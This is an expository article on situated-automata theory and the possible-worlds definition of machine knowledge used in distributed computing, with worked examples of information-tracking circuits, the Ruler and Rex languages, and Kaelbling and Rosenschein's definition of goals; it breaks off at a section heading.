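# Situated automata and knowledge in distributed systems: agents described by what their states reveal about the environment

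## What it means to say that a machine knows something

Situated-automata theory describes a machine by what its internal states reveal about its surroundings. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed it in the 1980s at SRI International, a research institute in California, as a basis for programming robots. In the same years, theorists of distributed computing, the study of separate computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, used almost the same idea to prove what such computers can and cannot do together. Both bodies of work are based on the definition that a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the machine would be in its present internal state.

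Engineers spoke of machines knowing things well before anyone had defined precisely what this meant. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the everyday example of a computer that sends data in packets. Once the sender receives an acknowledgement, its designers will say that it knows the packet arrived and can discard its own copy. Formal proofs about protocols, the rules that fix which messages each computer sends and when, left out the word "knows", and Halpern and Moses thought this made the proofs harder to follow. Using the word in a proof requires a precise definition, and there was more than one candidate.

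### Stored sentences and correlated states

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the usual view in artificial intelligence at the time, which he called the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach. On this view, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or encodes other sentences from which that sentence can be derived in a suitable logic. Suppose a robot's memory holds "the book is in room 1 or room 2" and "the book is not in room 2". The robot counts as knowing that the book is in room 1, because this follows from the two sentences together in one step of inference.

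The situated-automata approach looks for knowledge in the relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. For example, a robot might have a bumper that closes a switch, changing the voltage on a wire from 0 to 1. If the wire is at 1 only when the bumper is touching something, then a 1 on the wire carries the information that there is contact, even though the robot contains no sentence about walls or contact. A situated automaton is a finite-state machine (one with a fixed, finite set of internal states) that a designer analyses in this way, together with the environment it senses and acts on.

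Both approaches use logic. In the first, the machine stores formulas in its memory and operates on them. In the second, the designer uses formulas to describe the machine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed out that a machine described in the second way can satisfy the standard logic of knowledge without storing any formulas.

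The motive was partly practical. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) acknowledges that stored sentences have a clear meaning to the designer and that symbolic logic applies to them. But a machine in fast, continuous contact with the world often has no time to derive facts from a database and keep the database up to date. Rosenschein and Kaelbling wanted to keep the meaning and drop the run-time inference. To do this, a value in memory must stand for a definite condition in the world, and the machine's construction must guarantee that the condition holds whenever the value occurs. A value with this guarantee is called "veridical". The choice of value is arbitrary, so different values in two parts of a machine may represent the same fact, and the same value may have different meanings in different parts.

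The two tests for knowledge can disagree in either direction. The bumper wire passes only the second. A robot whose memory holds the sentence "the door is open" because a programmer guessed correctly passes only the first, since the memory would hold the same sentence if the door were shut. The second test can still be applied to sentences, because a sentence in memory is part of the machine's state, and a designer can ask what conditions in the environment reliably go with it.

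### The definition

"Reliably" and "every possible situation" need exact definitions. *What Can Machines Know?*, a 1986 conference paper by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, gives definitions that cover robots, sensors, computers on a network and the components of a single machine, all of which count as agents.

An agent's local state is its internal state at one moment. The environment is everything relevant to the analysis that is not part of an agent's own internal state. Put the state of the environment, e, together with the local states of all n agents at one moment, and the result is the global state:

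⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩

A run is one complete history of the global state over time. A point is a run together with a time, written (r, m). The system is the set of all runs that the designer or analyst counts as possible. With these in hand the definition takes one line:

Agent i knows p at the point (r, m), written Kᵢ p, if p is true at every point of the system where i has the same local state as at (r, m).

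Rosenschein and Kaelbling described the same idea in different terms. They called a run a trajectory or a "world", and treated a proposition as a set of world-time pairs. For a storage location a in the machine, M(v) is the set of pairs at which a has the value v. When a has the value v, it carries the information that p if every pair in M(v) is also in p. This matches the definition of K, with the location as the agent and its value as the agent's local state.

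The idea of analysing knowledge through possible worlds came from philosophy, where Jaakko Hintikka developed it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Halpern and Moses remark that their version replaces worlds with points and persons with processors. A philosopher modelling a person with possible worlds usually has to stipulate which worlds that person considers possible. This is unnecessary for a machine, because the list of runs and the machine's wiring already determine which points share a local state.

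### A thermometer with three readings

A small constructed example illustrates the definition. A room can have one of six temperatures: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 degrees. There are six runs, one for each temperature, and the temperature stays the same throughout a run. The only agent is a thermometer, which shows LOW at 0 and 5 degrees, MID at 10 and 15, and HIGH at 20 and 25. Its reading is its entire local state.

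Let p be the fact that the room is below 12 degrees. In every run where the thermometer shows LOW, the room is at 0 or 5 degrees, so p is true and the thermometer knows p. When it shows HIGH, it knows that p is false. When it shows MID, it doesn't know whether p is true, because the room could be at 10 degrees or 15. The thermometer never knows what time it is, because its reading is the same at every moment of a run. To know the time, it would need a clock whose reading was part of its local state.

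A fact about the temperature corresponds to the set of temperatures at which it holds, so six possible temperatures give 64 facts. Each reading is consistent with two temperatures, and it settles a fact if the fact holds at both or at neither. Each reading therefore settles 32 of the 64 facts, but the thermometer knows whether a fact holds regardless of the reading for only 8 of them.

Now suppose the designer learns that the heating in this building never leaves the room at 15 degrees, and removes that run from the system.

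| Reading | Temperatures, six runs | Below 12 degrees? | Temperatures, five runs | Below 12 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 0, 5 | knows it is true | 0, 5 | knows it is true |
| MID | 10, 15 | does not know | 10 | knows it is true |
| HIGH | 20, 25 | knows it is false | 20, 25 | knows it is false |

At MID the thermometer now knows that the room is below 12 degrees. In fact it knows the exact temperature. Nobody has touched the instrument. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, make the same observation about robots: the more constrained the rest of the system, the more a designer can infer from a given internal state, and hence the more information the state contains. The constraints may include facts about how the robot itself will behave. (Not every kind of knowledge grows. With six runs the thermometer at MID also knew that it did not know p,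 and with five that piece of knowledge is gone, since the ignorance it was about is gone.)

Adding runs has the opposite effect. If we put back the sixth run and add a seventh, in which the room is at 25 degrees and a fault has stuck the thermometer at LOW, the reading LOW now occurs at 0, 5 and 25 degrees. At LOW, the thermometer therefore no longer knows that the room is below 12, even in the run where the room is at 0 degrees and the thermometer is working perfectly. A fault that almost never happens removes as much knowledge as one that happens every day, because K depends only on whether a run is possible, not on how likely it is. Rosenschein later worked with Michal Irani, a visiting student, on a version of the theory in which the relation between state and environment is probabilistic.

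Any claim about what a machine knows depends on which runs are considered possible. Two analysts who agree about every gate in a circuit can disagree about what it knows if only one of them allows for sensor failures. Fisher and Immerman (1985) found something similar for protocols in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*. By restricting attention to certain sets of global states, they obtained different definitions of knowledge, each appropriate for some purpose, with fundamentally different properties.

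The analyst also has to choose what goes into the local state. Suppose the room warms from 5 degrees to 10 during a run. The thermometer's reading goes from LOW to MID, and the instrument keeps no record of the earlier reading. If the local state is just the current reading, the thermometer at MID does not know that the room was colder before. It does know this if the analyst defines the local state as its complete history. Halpern and Moses allow either choice, but prefer the complete history for proving that something is impossible, because a task that is impossible for agents with perfect memory is impossible for all other agents too. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used the current state, so their machines can forget. This is the natural choice for a robot, whose memory is finite.

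### Why the logic is S5

The standard logic of knowledge, called S5, adds four axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. For K, these follow from the meaning of "same local state", though critics sometimes read them as psychological claims about an ideal thinker. Given an agent and a point, let S be the set of all points at which the agent has the same local state as at the given point. Then K p means that p is true at every point in S.

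- K p → p. Whatever the agent knows is true. The present point is itself a member of S, so anything true throughout S is true here.
- (K p ∧ K(p → q)) → K q. The agent knows the consequences of what it knows. At every point of S both p and "if p then q" are true, and therefore q is true there too.
- K p → K K p. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Go to any other point of S. The agent's local state is the same there, so the points that share it again form the set S, and p is still true throughout. K p therefore holds at every point of S, which is what K K p means.
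- ¬K p → K ¬K p. If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. In this case p fails somewhere in S. Seen from any other point of S the relevant set is still S, with the same failure in it, so K p is false at all of them.
- The rule: if p is true at every point of the system, so is K p. S contains only points of the system.

A machine can satisfy the third and fourth axioms without being able to inspect its own mind, although the axioms sound as though they require it. The thermometer satisfies both when it reads MID. It does not know whether the room is below 12 degrees, and it knows that it does not know. This means only that at every point where the thermometer reads MID, that reading leaves the question open.

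Philosophers have long objected to S5 as a description of people, because people fail to see the consequences of what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues accept that the axioms may be wrong for some notions of knowledge but hold that they are beyond dispute for this one, and the short proofs support them. They did question whether S5 is complete, that is, whether it captures everything true of K, and found that it needs further axioms under some assumptions about how agents observe and communicate.

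### More than one agent

A group of agents has distributed knowledge of p at a point if p is true at every point where all the members have the same local states as they do at the original point. Distributed knowledge is what follows from the members' combined local states. For example, if one agent knows p and another knows that p implies q, the group has distributed knowledge of q, even when neither agent knows q.

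Common knowledge of p in a group means that everyone in the group knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This holds exactly when p is true at every point reachable from the present one in a finite number of steps, where each step joins two points at which some member of the group has the same local state.

Papers from the 1980s often call distributed knowledge "implicit knowledge", as Halpern and Moses did before they changed the term. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits John McCarthy with showing, in 1978, why common knowledge matters to artificial intelligence, and Halpern and Moses with showing why it matters to distributed computing. Halpern and Moses proved that messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge. The operators for distributed and common knowledge both obey S5, for the same reason that K does.

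### Knowledge from the outside

Fagin and colleagues call K external. A designer ascribes it while reasoning about a system, and the machine cannot consult it to answer questions. The thermometer at LOW knows that the room is below 12 degrees, below 13 degrees, and not at 20 degrees. It also knows every theorem of arithmetic, since a theorem is true at all points. The machine stores nothing for any of these facts, so knowing infinitely many of them takes no extra memory.

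Halpern and Moses apply this definition to the extreme case of a machine with only one possible state. A thermometer with a single word painted on its face, for example, would still know whatever is true throughout the system, such as the fact that the room is never above 25 degrees. Many readers will find this too generous, and the definition does differ from ordinary usage here. Halpern and Moses themselves say that there is no single correct answer to what a processor knows. For some purposes they would count only what is in its database, and where knowledge has to match what a machine can actually do, they would take its computing power into account. The same generosity leads to the complaint that a machine may "know" a number's factors even when it has no practical way to find them.

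K is still a good starting point because a machine's actions depend on its local state. Suppose that a robot does not know, in this sense, that its path is clear. Then there is a possible point at which it has the same local state and the path is blocked. A deterministic program that moves the robot forward in its present state will also move it forward at that point, so no such program can make the robot advance now and guarantee that it advances only when the path is clear. K therefore limits which facts a machine can reliably act on, whatever its program or processor speed. A particular machine may not be able to act on every fact it knows in this sense. The bumper robot can easily act on what its switch detects, since a wire from the switch to the brake is enough, but a machine may have no realistic way to use facts that take long computation to extract.

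The first axiom makes mistakes awkward to describe. If knowledge is always true, a machine cannot know something false, and K alone cannot represent error. When the stuck thermometer shows LOW in a warm room, an analyst who included that run in the system will say that LOW never carried the information that the room was cold. An analyst who left the run out will have wrongly said that the thermometer knows the room is cold, because the actual course of events was not in the system. Either way, the mistake is in someone's model of the world and not in the machine. For engineering, this is arguably where it belongs, since the designer has to list the circumstances under which the guarantee holds, though the guarantee is only as reliable as that list.

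### Two research lines, one notion

The people involved were in close touch. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses presented the first version of their paper at a conference on distributed computing in Vancouver in August 1984. Halpern worked at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose. Moses was his doctoral student at Stanford and finished a dissertation on the same subject, *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Moses 1986). SRI was a few miles from Stanford. Rosenschein had joined its artificial intelligence centre in 1980 and became its director in 1984. Kaelbling arrived there that year with a Stanford degree in philosophy. Both left in 1988 for Teleos Research, a company Rosenschein founded.

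The two lines of work were not entirely independent. Halpern and Moses say in a footnote that Cynthia Dwork, a theorist of distributed computing, and Rosenschein, independently of her, first suggested particular interpretations of this type to them. Rosenschein in turn cites their 1984 paper in his own of 1985. By 1986 both lines appeared in the same volume, *Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge*, which Halpern edited. It includes a paper by Rosenschein and Kaelbling on digital machines and papers on distributed systems by Dwork and Moses and by Fischer and Immerman.

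In the same year, Fagin and colleagues stated that researchers in artificial intelligence and distributed systems were using the same notion of knowledge because it matched the way designers already reasoned. They also noted that the two fields' habits differed. When sensors observe terrain or weather, the environment exists first, and the agents' initial states depend on what they observe of it. In some work on computer networks, "the environment" is only the starting values of certain variables inside the machines, so the agents' initial states together determine it completely.

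Halpern and Moses used the definition to work out what the members of a given system could come to know. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used it for design, wanting to choose the knowledge first and then find a circuit whose states would carry it.

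## A circuit that tracks conditions in its environment

A robot that knows whether its path is clear needs a circuit whose states carry that information. *Synthesizing Information-Tracking Automata from Environment Descriptions*, a 1989 paper by Rosenschein that Rosenschein and Kaelbling included in their 1990 report, shows how to derive such a circuit. The designer writes down how the environment can change, what the sensor signals mean and which conditions the machine should track. A compiler then produces a sequential circuit, which has memory and updates its stored values at each clock tick. Each update takes a fixed time, and whenever the circuit holds a value, the condition that value represents is true. The method covers only the robot's perception, and a companion language called Gapps handles the choice of actions.

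### The meaning of a stored value

A location is any place in a machine that can hold a value, such as a wire or a register. As before, the meaning of a value v at a location a is the set of points at which a holds v:

M_a(v) = {(r, m) : a holds v at (r, m)}

Rosenschein treats two locations a and b together as a single compound location [a, b], whose values are pairs. The pair [u, v] occurs at exactly those points where a holds u and b holds v, so its meaning is the intersection of their meanings:

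M_[a,b]([u, v]) = M_a(u) ∩ M_b(v)

Rosenschein calls this property spatial monotonicity. If u carries the information that p, and v carries the information that q, the pair carries the information that p and q are both true. Looking at a second location can only shrink the set of possible points, so it never removes information the first carried. Two designers can therefore build separate parts of a machine, prove a guarantee for each, and rely on both guarantees in the whole. The pair may also carry information that neither location carries alone, which is distributed knowledge inside a single machine.

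Rosenschein and Kaelbling had already treated a machine's own components as knowers in their 1986 paper, starting with single logic gates and delays. Rapaport's *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a set of reviews of the volume in which the paper appeared, lists a principle of "self-awareness" among the paper's axioms: if a component x has the value v, then x knows that x has the value v. The principle requires less than its name suggests. Even a wire satisfies it, because every point in M_x(v) is by definition a point where x has the value v.

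Suppose that wire a is at 1 only when a robot's left bumper is touching something, and wire b is at 1 only when the right bumper is. An AND gate connected to both wires outputs 1 only when both are at 1, so a 1 on its output carries the information that both bumpers are in contact. A 1 from an OR gate carries the information that at least one bumper is in contact, but not which one. A delay outputs whatever it received one tick earlier. If wire a feeds a delay, a 1 on the delay's output means that the left bumper was in contact one tick ago, though it may no longer be if things move fast enough.

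An OR gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs produce the same output, 1. The meaning of that output is the union of the meanings of the three pairs. For this reason, Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe mapping values through a function as a form of forgetting. Later gates cannot recover a distinction that an earlier gate has removed, unless a second wire carries it around that gate.

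### Choosing the meanings first

M_a(v) describes a machine that already exists, since the points at which a value occurs depend on the wiring. A designer starts from the other end, with a list of values and a decision about what each should mean. Rosenschein packages these decisions in an informational data type, which has three parts (D, M, R). D is the set of values that a location can hold. The meaning function M assigns each value its intended meaning, a condition on the world. The representation function R goes the other way, from a condition to the value that the machine should store when the condition holds. R has to satisfy one constraint for every condition p:

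p ⊆ M(R(p))

Conditions are sets of points, so this means that p implies the meaning of the value chosen to represent it. Storing a condition may weaken it but must never strengthen it.

Rosenschein gives the example of a location that stores a lower bound on Fred's age. Its values are pairs such as [1, 14], which means that Fred is at least 14. If the condition to store is "Fred is 14 or 15", the best available value is [1, 14], and the upper limit is lost. The value [1, 3] would also satisfy the constraint, but it is less informative, so Rosenschein generally assumes that R returns a value as specific as the type allows. The first number in the pair is a "valid bit". When it is 0, the pair means nothing, whatever the second number is. Every type needs such a value because the machine has to hold something even when it has no information.

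Information often has to move from one type to another. If v has the meaning M₁(v) in one type, the corresponding value in a second type is R₂(M₁(v)). Suppose a second location should be at 1 only if Fred can vote, and the designer knows that 18-year-olds can vote. The translation is then a comparison of the stored age with 18, combined with the valid bit in an AND gate. A program that reasons with stored sentences would apply the rule about voting while it ran. Here the designer applies it once, and what remains is a comparator and a gate. Neither contains a symbol for Fred. (If the machine had to deal with different people at different times, its values would have to encode who they were about.)

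Rosenschein uses the letter M both for the intended meaning of a value and for the set of points at which the value really occurs. The two can differ, for example when a designer intends a wire to mean "contact" but connects it badly. A location is veridical if all its values are veridical. Below, M_a(v) stands for the intended meaning.

### The machine that follows from the description

The designer also has to describe the environment. The initial condition p₀ is what is true at time 0. The strongest postcondition function S turns a condition that holds now into the strongest condition that must then hold at the next tick:

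S(p) = {(r, m + 1) : (r, m) ∈ p}

For example, if an object is in cell 3 and can only stay put or move one cell to the right, the strongest conclusion about its next position is that it will be in cell 3 or 4.

This appears circular because the possible runs depend partly on what the machine does, and the machine does not exist yet. Nobody can therefore state p₀ and S exactly, so Rosenschein allows approximations, provided they are no stronger than the truth. A cautious description of the environment leaves the machine with less information, but the guarantee still holds.

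Given types for the input location, in, and the internal location, a, the descriptions determine a machine with these two components:

v₀ = R_a(p₀)

f(u, v) = R_a(S(M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v)))

The initial value v₀ represents what is true at the start. The next-state function f maps the input u and the old stored value v to the new stored value. The new value represents, in the type of a, what must be true one tick later given everything that u and v mean together. Rosenschein calls this the machine induced by the dynamics of the world, because the designer has no further choices to make once the types and the environment are settled.

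The proof that a is veridical uses induction on time to show that, at every point (r, m), the intended meaning of a's value is true.

1. At time 0, the point (r, 0) is in p₀. By the constraint on R, p₀ implies M_a(R_a(p₀)), which is M_a(v₀). Since a holds v₀ at time 0, the claim is true there.
2. Suppose the claim is true at (r, m), where a holds v and the input is u. Then (r, m) is in M_a(v). If the input is veridical, (r, m) is also in M_in(u), and so it is in the intersection of the two.
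3. By the definition of S, the next point (r, m + 1) is in S(M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v)).
4. By the constraint on R, that point is also in the meaning of the value that represents this condition. That value is f(u, v), and f(u, v) is what a holds at time m + 1. The claim is therefore true at the next tick.

The second step assumes that the inputs are veridical, which nothing in the construction can establish. The proof shows that what the memory stores is true if the sensor readings are true. If a sensor gives even one reading whose intended meaning is false, the second step fails at that tick, and every later stored value may be false too. Whether a sensor is veridical depends on physics and on which faults the designer was willing to leave out of the system.

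The proof also leaves open how large the circuit will be. A circuit two gates deep can compute any function on a finite set of values, so a constant-time update always exists in principle. But as Rosenschein points out, such a circuit may need exponentially many gates, which would make the result only of academic interest. Keeping the circuit small depends on choosing the types well.

### An object on ten cells

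In the following constructed example, the induced machine tracks an object in a row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. At each tick the object stays where it is or moves one cell to the right, and at cell 9 it can only stay. A sensor reports a cell number that is off by at most one, so a reading of 4 means the object is in cell 3, 4 or 5. The machine stores an interval [lo, hi], which means the object is somewhere from cell lo to cell hi. The object could start anywhere, so v₀ is [0, 9].

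| Tick | Stored interval | Reading | Interval and reading together | Stored for the next tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 9] | 4 | [3, 5] | [3, 6] |
| 1 | [3, 6] | 6 | [5, 6] | [5, 7] |
| 2 | [5, 7] | 8 | [7, 7] | [7, 8] |

The fourth column is the intersection M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v), and the last column is the result of applying S to it. At tick 1, the reading of 6 allows cells 5 to 7 and the stored interval allows cells 3 to 6, so only 5 and 6 remain. The object may then move right, so the machine stores [5, 7]. At tick 2, the reading and the stored interval together determine the exact cell, although the reading alone would have left three possibilities.

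For a reading u, the whole update comes down to a little arithmetic:

new lo = max(lo, u − 1)

new hi = min(hi + 1, u + 2, 9)

Nothing in this calculation searches through possible worlds. The designer did that in working out the formula.

In this environment, an interval can represent the object's possible present positions exactly. Each reading allows a few neighbouring cells, and a possible step to the right extends that row by one, so the possible cells never have a gap. If the object could instead stay or jump two cells, an object known to be in cell 3 would next be in cell 3 or cell 5. The best available interval would be [3, 5], which includes cell 4 even though the object cannot be there. The stored value would still be true, but weaker than necessary.

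Suppose the machine stores only a lower bound. It then needs 10 possible values instead of 55 possible intervals, and its update is new lo = max(lo, u − 1). The same three readings raise the bound from 0 to 3, then 5, then 7. These match the lower ends of the intervals in the table, because hi is not used to calculate lo. But the machine no longer has an upper limit. After the reading of 6, the interval machine knows that the object will not be in cell 8 at the next tick, so a robot could safely cross the row there. The lower-bound machine can never rule out cell 8, since even a reading of 9 raises the bound only to 8. Whether this matters depends on the robot's task, and finding the smallest state that suffices for a given task is a separate problem.

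Storing less also makes faults harder to notice. If the object is in cell 2 but a faulty sensor reports 8 at the first tick and 2 at the second, the interval machine goes from [0, 9] to [7, 9] and then to [7, 4], which contains no cells. An empty interval can occur only if a premise is false, so a designer could use it as an alarm. The lower-bound machine goes to 7 and stays there unless the sensor next reports 9. Intervals do not catch every fault, though. If the stored interval is [3, 6] and the sensor reports 4 when the object is in cell 6, the interval machine stores [3, 6] again. This looks normal, but it is false if the object moves to cell 7.

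Spatial monotonicity helps when there are more objects to track. A single state covering five such objects would need 55⁵ values, or about 503 million. Five separate trackers need only five copies of the small circuit, and all their guarantees hold together. Separate trackers can leave information unused, however. If two objects can never share a cell, and the machine has placed one in cell 5 and the other in [5, 6], the two registers together carry the information that the second object is in cell 6. Neither tracker uses this information unless the designer connects them.

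### From rules to gates

In the example, a person worked out the update formula. For a complicated environment this is slow and easy to get wrong, and Rosenschein wanted a compiler to do at least part of the work.

Kaelbling (1987), in *Rex*, had already presented a programming language based on Lisp for describing these circuits, and reported using it for a variety of programs that controlled mobile robots. Its model of computation is the sequential circuit, so a Rex program adapts easily to parallel hardware and can even serve as the design of a custom chip. *Rex Programmer's Manual* (Kaelbling and Wilson, 1988) describes the language as a set of Lisp functions that define primitive machines, with methods for combining these into complex ones. The programmer can use the full power of Lisp, including recursion, to construct the circuit, but the finished circuit is fixed, which makes it easy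 to analyse what each part knows. The programmer must still decide what the circuit should compute.

Ruler, which Rosenschein built on top of Rex, starts from facts about the environment. In *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, part of a survey of research on agents, Wooldridge and Jennings (1994) quote an example Kaelbling used to explain Ruler. The programmer tells the compiler that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. A wire from bit 1 to the output would meet this request. To keep the output on after the rain stops, the circuit needs a memory and some input that guarantees the sun has not come out.

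Ruler's rules resemble those of Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the system answers questions by looking for proofs. Ruler adds the words "init", for what is true at the start, and "next", for what will be true one tick later. In a slightly simplified notation, the rules for the lower bound in the ten-cell example could look like this, with ":-" read as "if":

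```
init at_least(object, 0).
next at_least(object, L) :- at_least(object, L).
at_least(object, U - 1)  :- reading(sensor, U).
rconj at_least(object, max(L1, L2)) :-
      at_least(object, L1), at_least(object, L2).
```

The second line means that the object never moves left, and the third means that the sensor never overstates the position by more than one. The last rule specifies how the compiler merges two bounds into one. The rule's name is short for "representation of the conjunction".

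To find the next value of a location b, the compiler collects every expression e for which it can prove that b's intended meaning will be true at the next tick if b holds e:

N_b = {e : Γ ⊢ □(P_in(in) ∧ P_b(b) → next P_b(e))}

Here Γ is the programmer's list of facts, ⊢ means "proves", and □ means "at every point". P_b(e) is the formula for what the value e means at b, and P_in is the corresponding formula for the input. The compiler works backwards from the goal, which is a bound for the next tick. The second rule reduces this to finding a bound that holds now. There are two such bounds, the stored bound, L, and the reading minus one, U − 1. The merging rule combines them into max(L, U − 1), which is the formula from the example. The compiler then passes this expression to Rex, which turns it into hardware. Similar rules give the upper bound of the interval.

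These rules have two kinds of argument. The compiler matches names like "object" while it searches for proofs, and these names do not appear in the circuit. For L and U, it builds an expression without knowing their values, and the circuit evaluates that expression later. Because the search happens before the circuit runs, a long search doesn't slow the robot down. Ruler drops any proof that uses more than one "next" rule, since the circuit moves forward one tick at a time. If it finds no proof for the initial value of a location, it sets the valid bit there to 0.

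Someone who stops the compiler early still gets a correct circuit. If the compiler in the example has found only the proof that uses the stored bound, the circuit keeps the bound at 0 forever, which is true but useless. If it has found only the proof that uses the sensor, the circuit stores U − 1 and forgets everything earlier. With readings of 4, 6 and 5, this circuit stores 3, 5 and 4, while the complete one stores 3, 5 and 5. Each proof contributes a true statement about the next tick, so a missing proof makes the stored value weaker but cannot make it false. Merging in another proof takes more hardware or time at each update, so Rosenschein suggests that the compiler could track the circuit's use of these resources and stop at a limit.

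All of this depends on the rules being true. If the programmer forgets that the object sometimes slips backwards, the circuit will contain the same mistake.

There is little evidence that Ruler was practical. Rosenschein successfully used it to compile several small examples of tracking objects and aggregating information. If the language for describing environments is unrestricted, the synthesis problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Ruler's restricted rules reduce this difficulty, but programmers could still write rule sets that required an enormous search, and the compiler could not detect cycles or redundant proofs. Rosenschein named visual perception and merging data from several sensors as areas where the method was still unproven. By the end of 1990, Rosenschein and Kaelbling had used the theory to analyse several existing algorithms that recognise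 objects in images. This helped them understand the algorithms better, but they did not see how to compile a description of such a domain into a recognition circuit. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote in 1994 that the theoretical limits of the approach were not well understood.

### Conditions that are only probable

Few real sensors are completely reliable, so an obvious extension is to let a value mean that some condition is probable. Spatial monotonicity then fails, because a condition may be very likely given the state of one component but very unlikely given the states of that component and another together.

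In a constructed example, a doorway has a light detector on each side. Out of 1,000 equally likely moments, glare from the sun sets off only the left detector at nine and only the right detector at another nine. At one other moment, a person standing in the doorway sets off both. The left detector therefore fires at ten moments, and the doorway is empty at nine of them, so the probability that the doorway is empty when the left detector fires is 0.9. The same is true of the right detector. When both fire, the probability is 0. If a designer built the two halves separately, each with a correct statement that the doorway is probably empty, the combined machine would give its strongest indication of an empty doorway when someone is standing in it.

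If p is certain, meaning true at every point in a set, it is also certain in any subset, but if p is true at only a proportion of the points, a subset may consist entirely of exceptions. The induced machine intersects the meanings of the input and the stored value at every tick, so this problem arises in the basic step of the construction as well as when large parts are wired together.

The remedy that Rosenschein developed with Irani uses what Rosenschein and Kaelbling call "stable probabilities". The designer asserts bounds on the probability of a condition given only partial information about the machine's state. "Stable" presumably means that a bound must hold whatever the rest of the state is. On that reading, the left detector's 0.9 is not stable, since a signal from the right one brings it down to 0. Suppose instead that a robot has a camera and a light meter. The camera's "path clear"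 signal is right 97 percent of the time overall, but only 80 percent of the time when the light meter reads "dark". If no other state of the robot makes the signal less reliable than that, the designer can assert 0.8 as a stable bound. This bound understates the signal's reliability in good light, and the designer must know in advance how each signal's reliability varies with the state of the other components. Rosenschein and Irani also built a prototype in Prolog which, like Ruler, assembled circuits from separately specified parts.

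## A robot whose actions are compiled from its goals

A tracking circuit can carry the information that a robot's path is clear, but another part of the robot has to convert that information into motor commands. Kaelbling and Rosenschein built this part with Gapps, Ruler's companion language. The designer writes a top-level goal and rules for breaking goals into simpler ones. The compiler then determines which action suits which circumstances and produces a circuit, which is the only part of this process that the finished robot contains.

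### Perception and action

The perception component contains all of the machine's memory and the circuitry that updates it at each tick. The action component has no memory and maps the perception component's current output to an action, such as a pair of wheel speeds.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had divided robots up differently. In his "subsumption" design, one layer avoids obstacles, another wanders and another explores, and each has its own connections from sensors to motors. Kaelbling and Rosenschein saw the appeal of building only as much perception as each behaviour requires, which discourages needless generality. But they thought the method led to very specific behaviours, and they wanted parts that designers could recombine. A module that locates walls, for example, can be used for steering, map-making and parking. With six kinds of information and six uses for each, separating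 perception from action takes 12 modules, whereas building a separate path for every combination takes up to 36.

Later experience gives this argument some support. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recalls that subsumption robots were soon speeding around laboratories while robots of the older kind were still planning. But Herbert, a subsumption robot that fetched soda cans in an office, was very unreliable, and Gat knew of no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. Gat also quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer meant redesigning the whole controller. These problems are evidence for independent modules in general, and separating perception from action is only one way to get them.

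Separating perception from action has a drawback, because what a signal means can depend on how the robot behaves. If a robot never reverses, a wall directly behind it cannot get closer, but someone who designs the perception component without knowing how the robot moves cannot use that fact. Kaelbling and Rosenschein accepted this drawback where it was small, because the separation lets the two components share only the data structures that pass between them.

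### What it means for a machine to have a goal

Kaelbling and Rosenschein distinguish static goals from dynamic ones. A static goal is just the designer's specification, and attributing it to the robot adds little. Dynamic goals change while the robot runs, so something in the machine must represent them. To define these goals without appealing to desires, Kaelbling and Rosenschein used the definition of knowledge again. Let N, for "Nirvana", be a fixed top-level goal. A location x in the machine has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N:

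G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

The rule for subgoals follows directly. Suppose x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q. Then p → q and q → N are both true at every point where x has its present value. Therefore p → N is also true at those points, which means x has the goal p. For example, if x has the goal of being in the kitchen and carries the information that going through door 4 leads there, then x also has the goal of going through door 4.

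Under this definition, committing to a subgoal is a kind of forgetting. In Kaelbling and Rosenschein's example, a hungry agent knows where to find two things to eat: the right drawer holds a sandwich, and the left drawer holds an apple. If a gate gives the same output whether or not the apple is there, that output still carries the information that opening the right drawer is a way to get food, but no longer that opening the left drawer is. A designer can say either that the machine has forgotten the apple or that it has committed to the right drawer.

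Kaelbling and Rosenschein mention in a footnote that False is always a goal under this definition, because "if False, then N" is true whatever N is. They set this problem aside because they were interested only in non-trivial goals. But whenever x carries the information that p is false, "if p, then N" is true at every relevant point, so p is a goal too. For example, if a robot knows that its battery is not on fire, then under this definition it has the goal that its battery is on fire.

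Ordinary goals are affected too. A robot that has to take a block to room 3 usually knows that the block is not there yet. "The block is in room 3" is then a goal simply because the robot knows it is false, and so is "the block is in room 7". Stating goals about the future, as in "the block will be in room 3", helps only partly, because the possible runs depend partly on the robot's own program. If the block never reaches room 7 in any run of the finished system, the robot knows that it never will, and "the block will be in room 7" is again a goal.

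An extra condition, that x must not carry the information that p is false, would exclude all these cases. The subgoal rule would then need the same condition. The definition would still differ from the ordinary idea of a goal, because it picks out conditions sufficient for N. If N is only that the block gets to room 3, then "the block gets to room 3 and the robot hits a wall" also implies N and counts as a goal. If the designer adds to N that the robot must not hit anything, "the block gets to room 3" no longer implies N, so it stops being a goal.

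G is therefore much less useful than K for analysing an existing machine. An analyst can use K to find out what a circuit knows, but using G to find out what it is trying to do would produce a list full of things the circuit knows to be false. Gapps avoids this problem because its compiler starts from goals that a person has written.

### From goals to condition-action pairs

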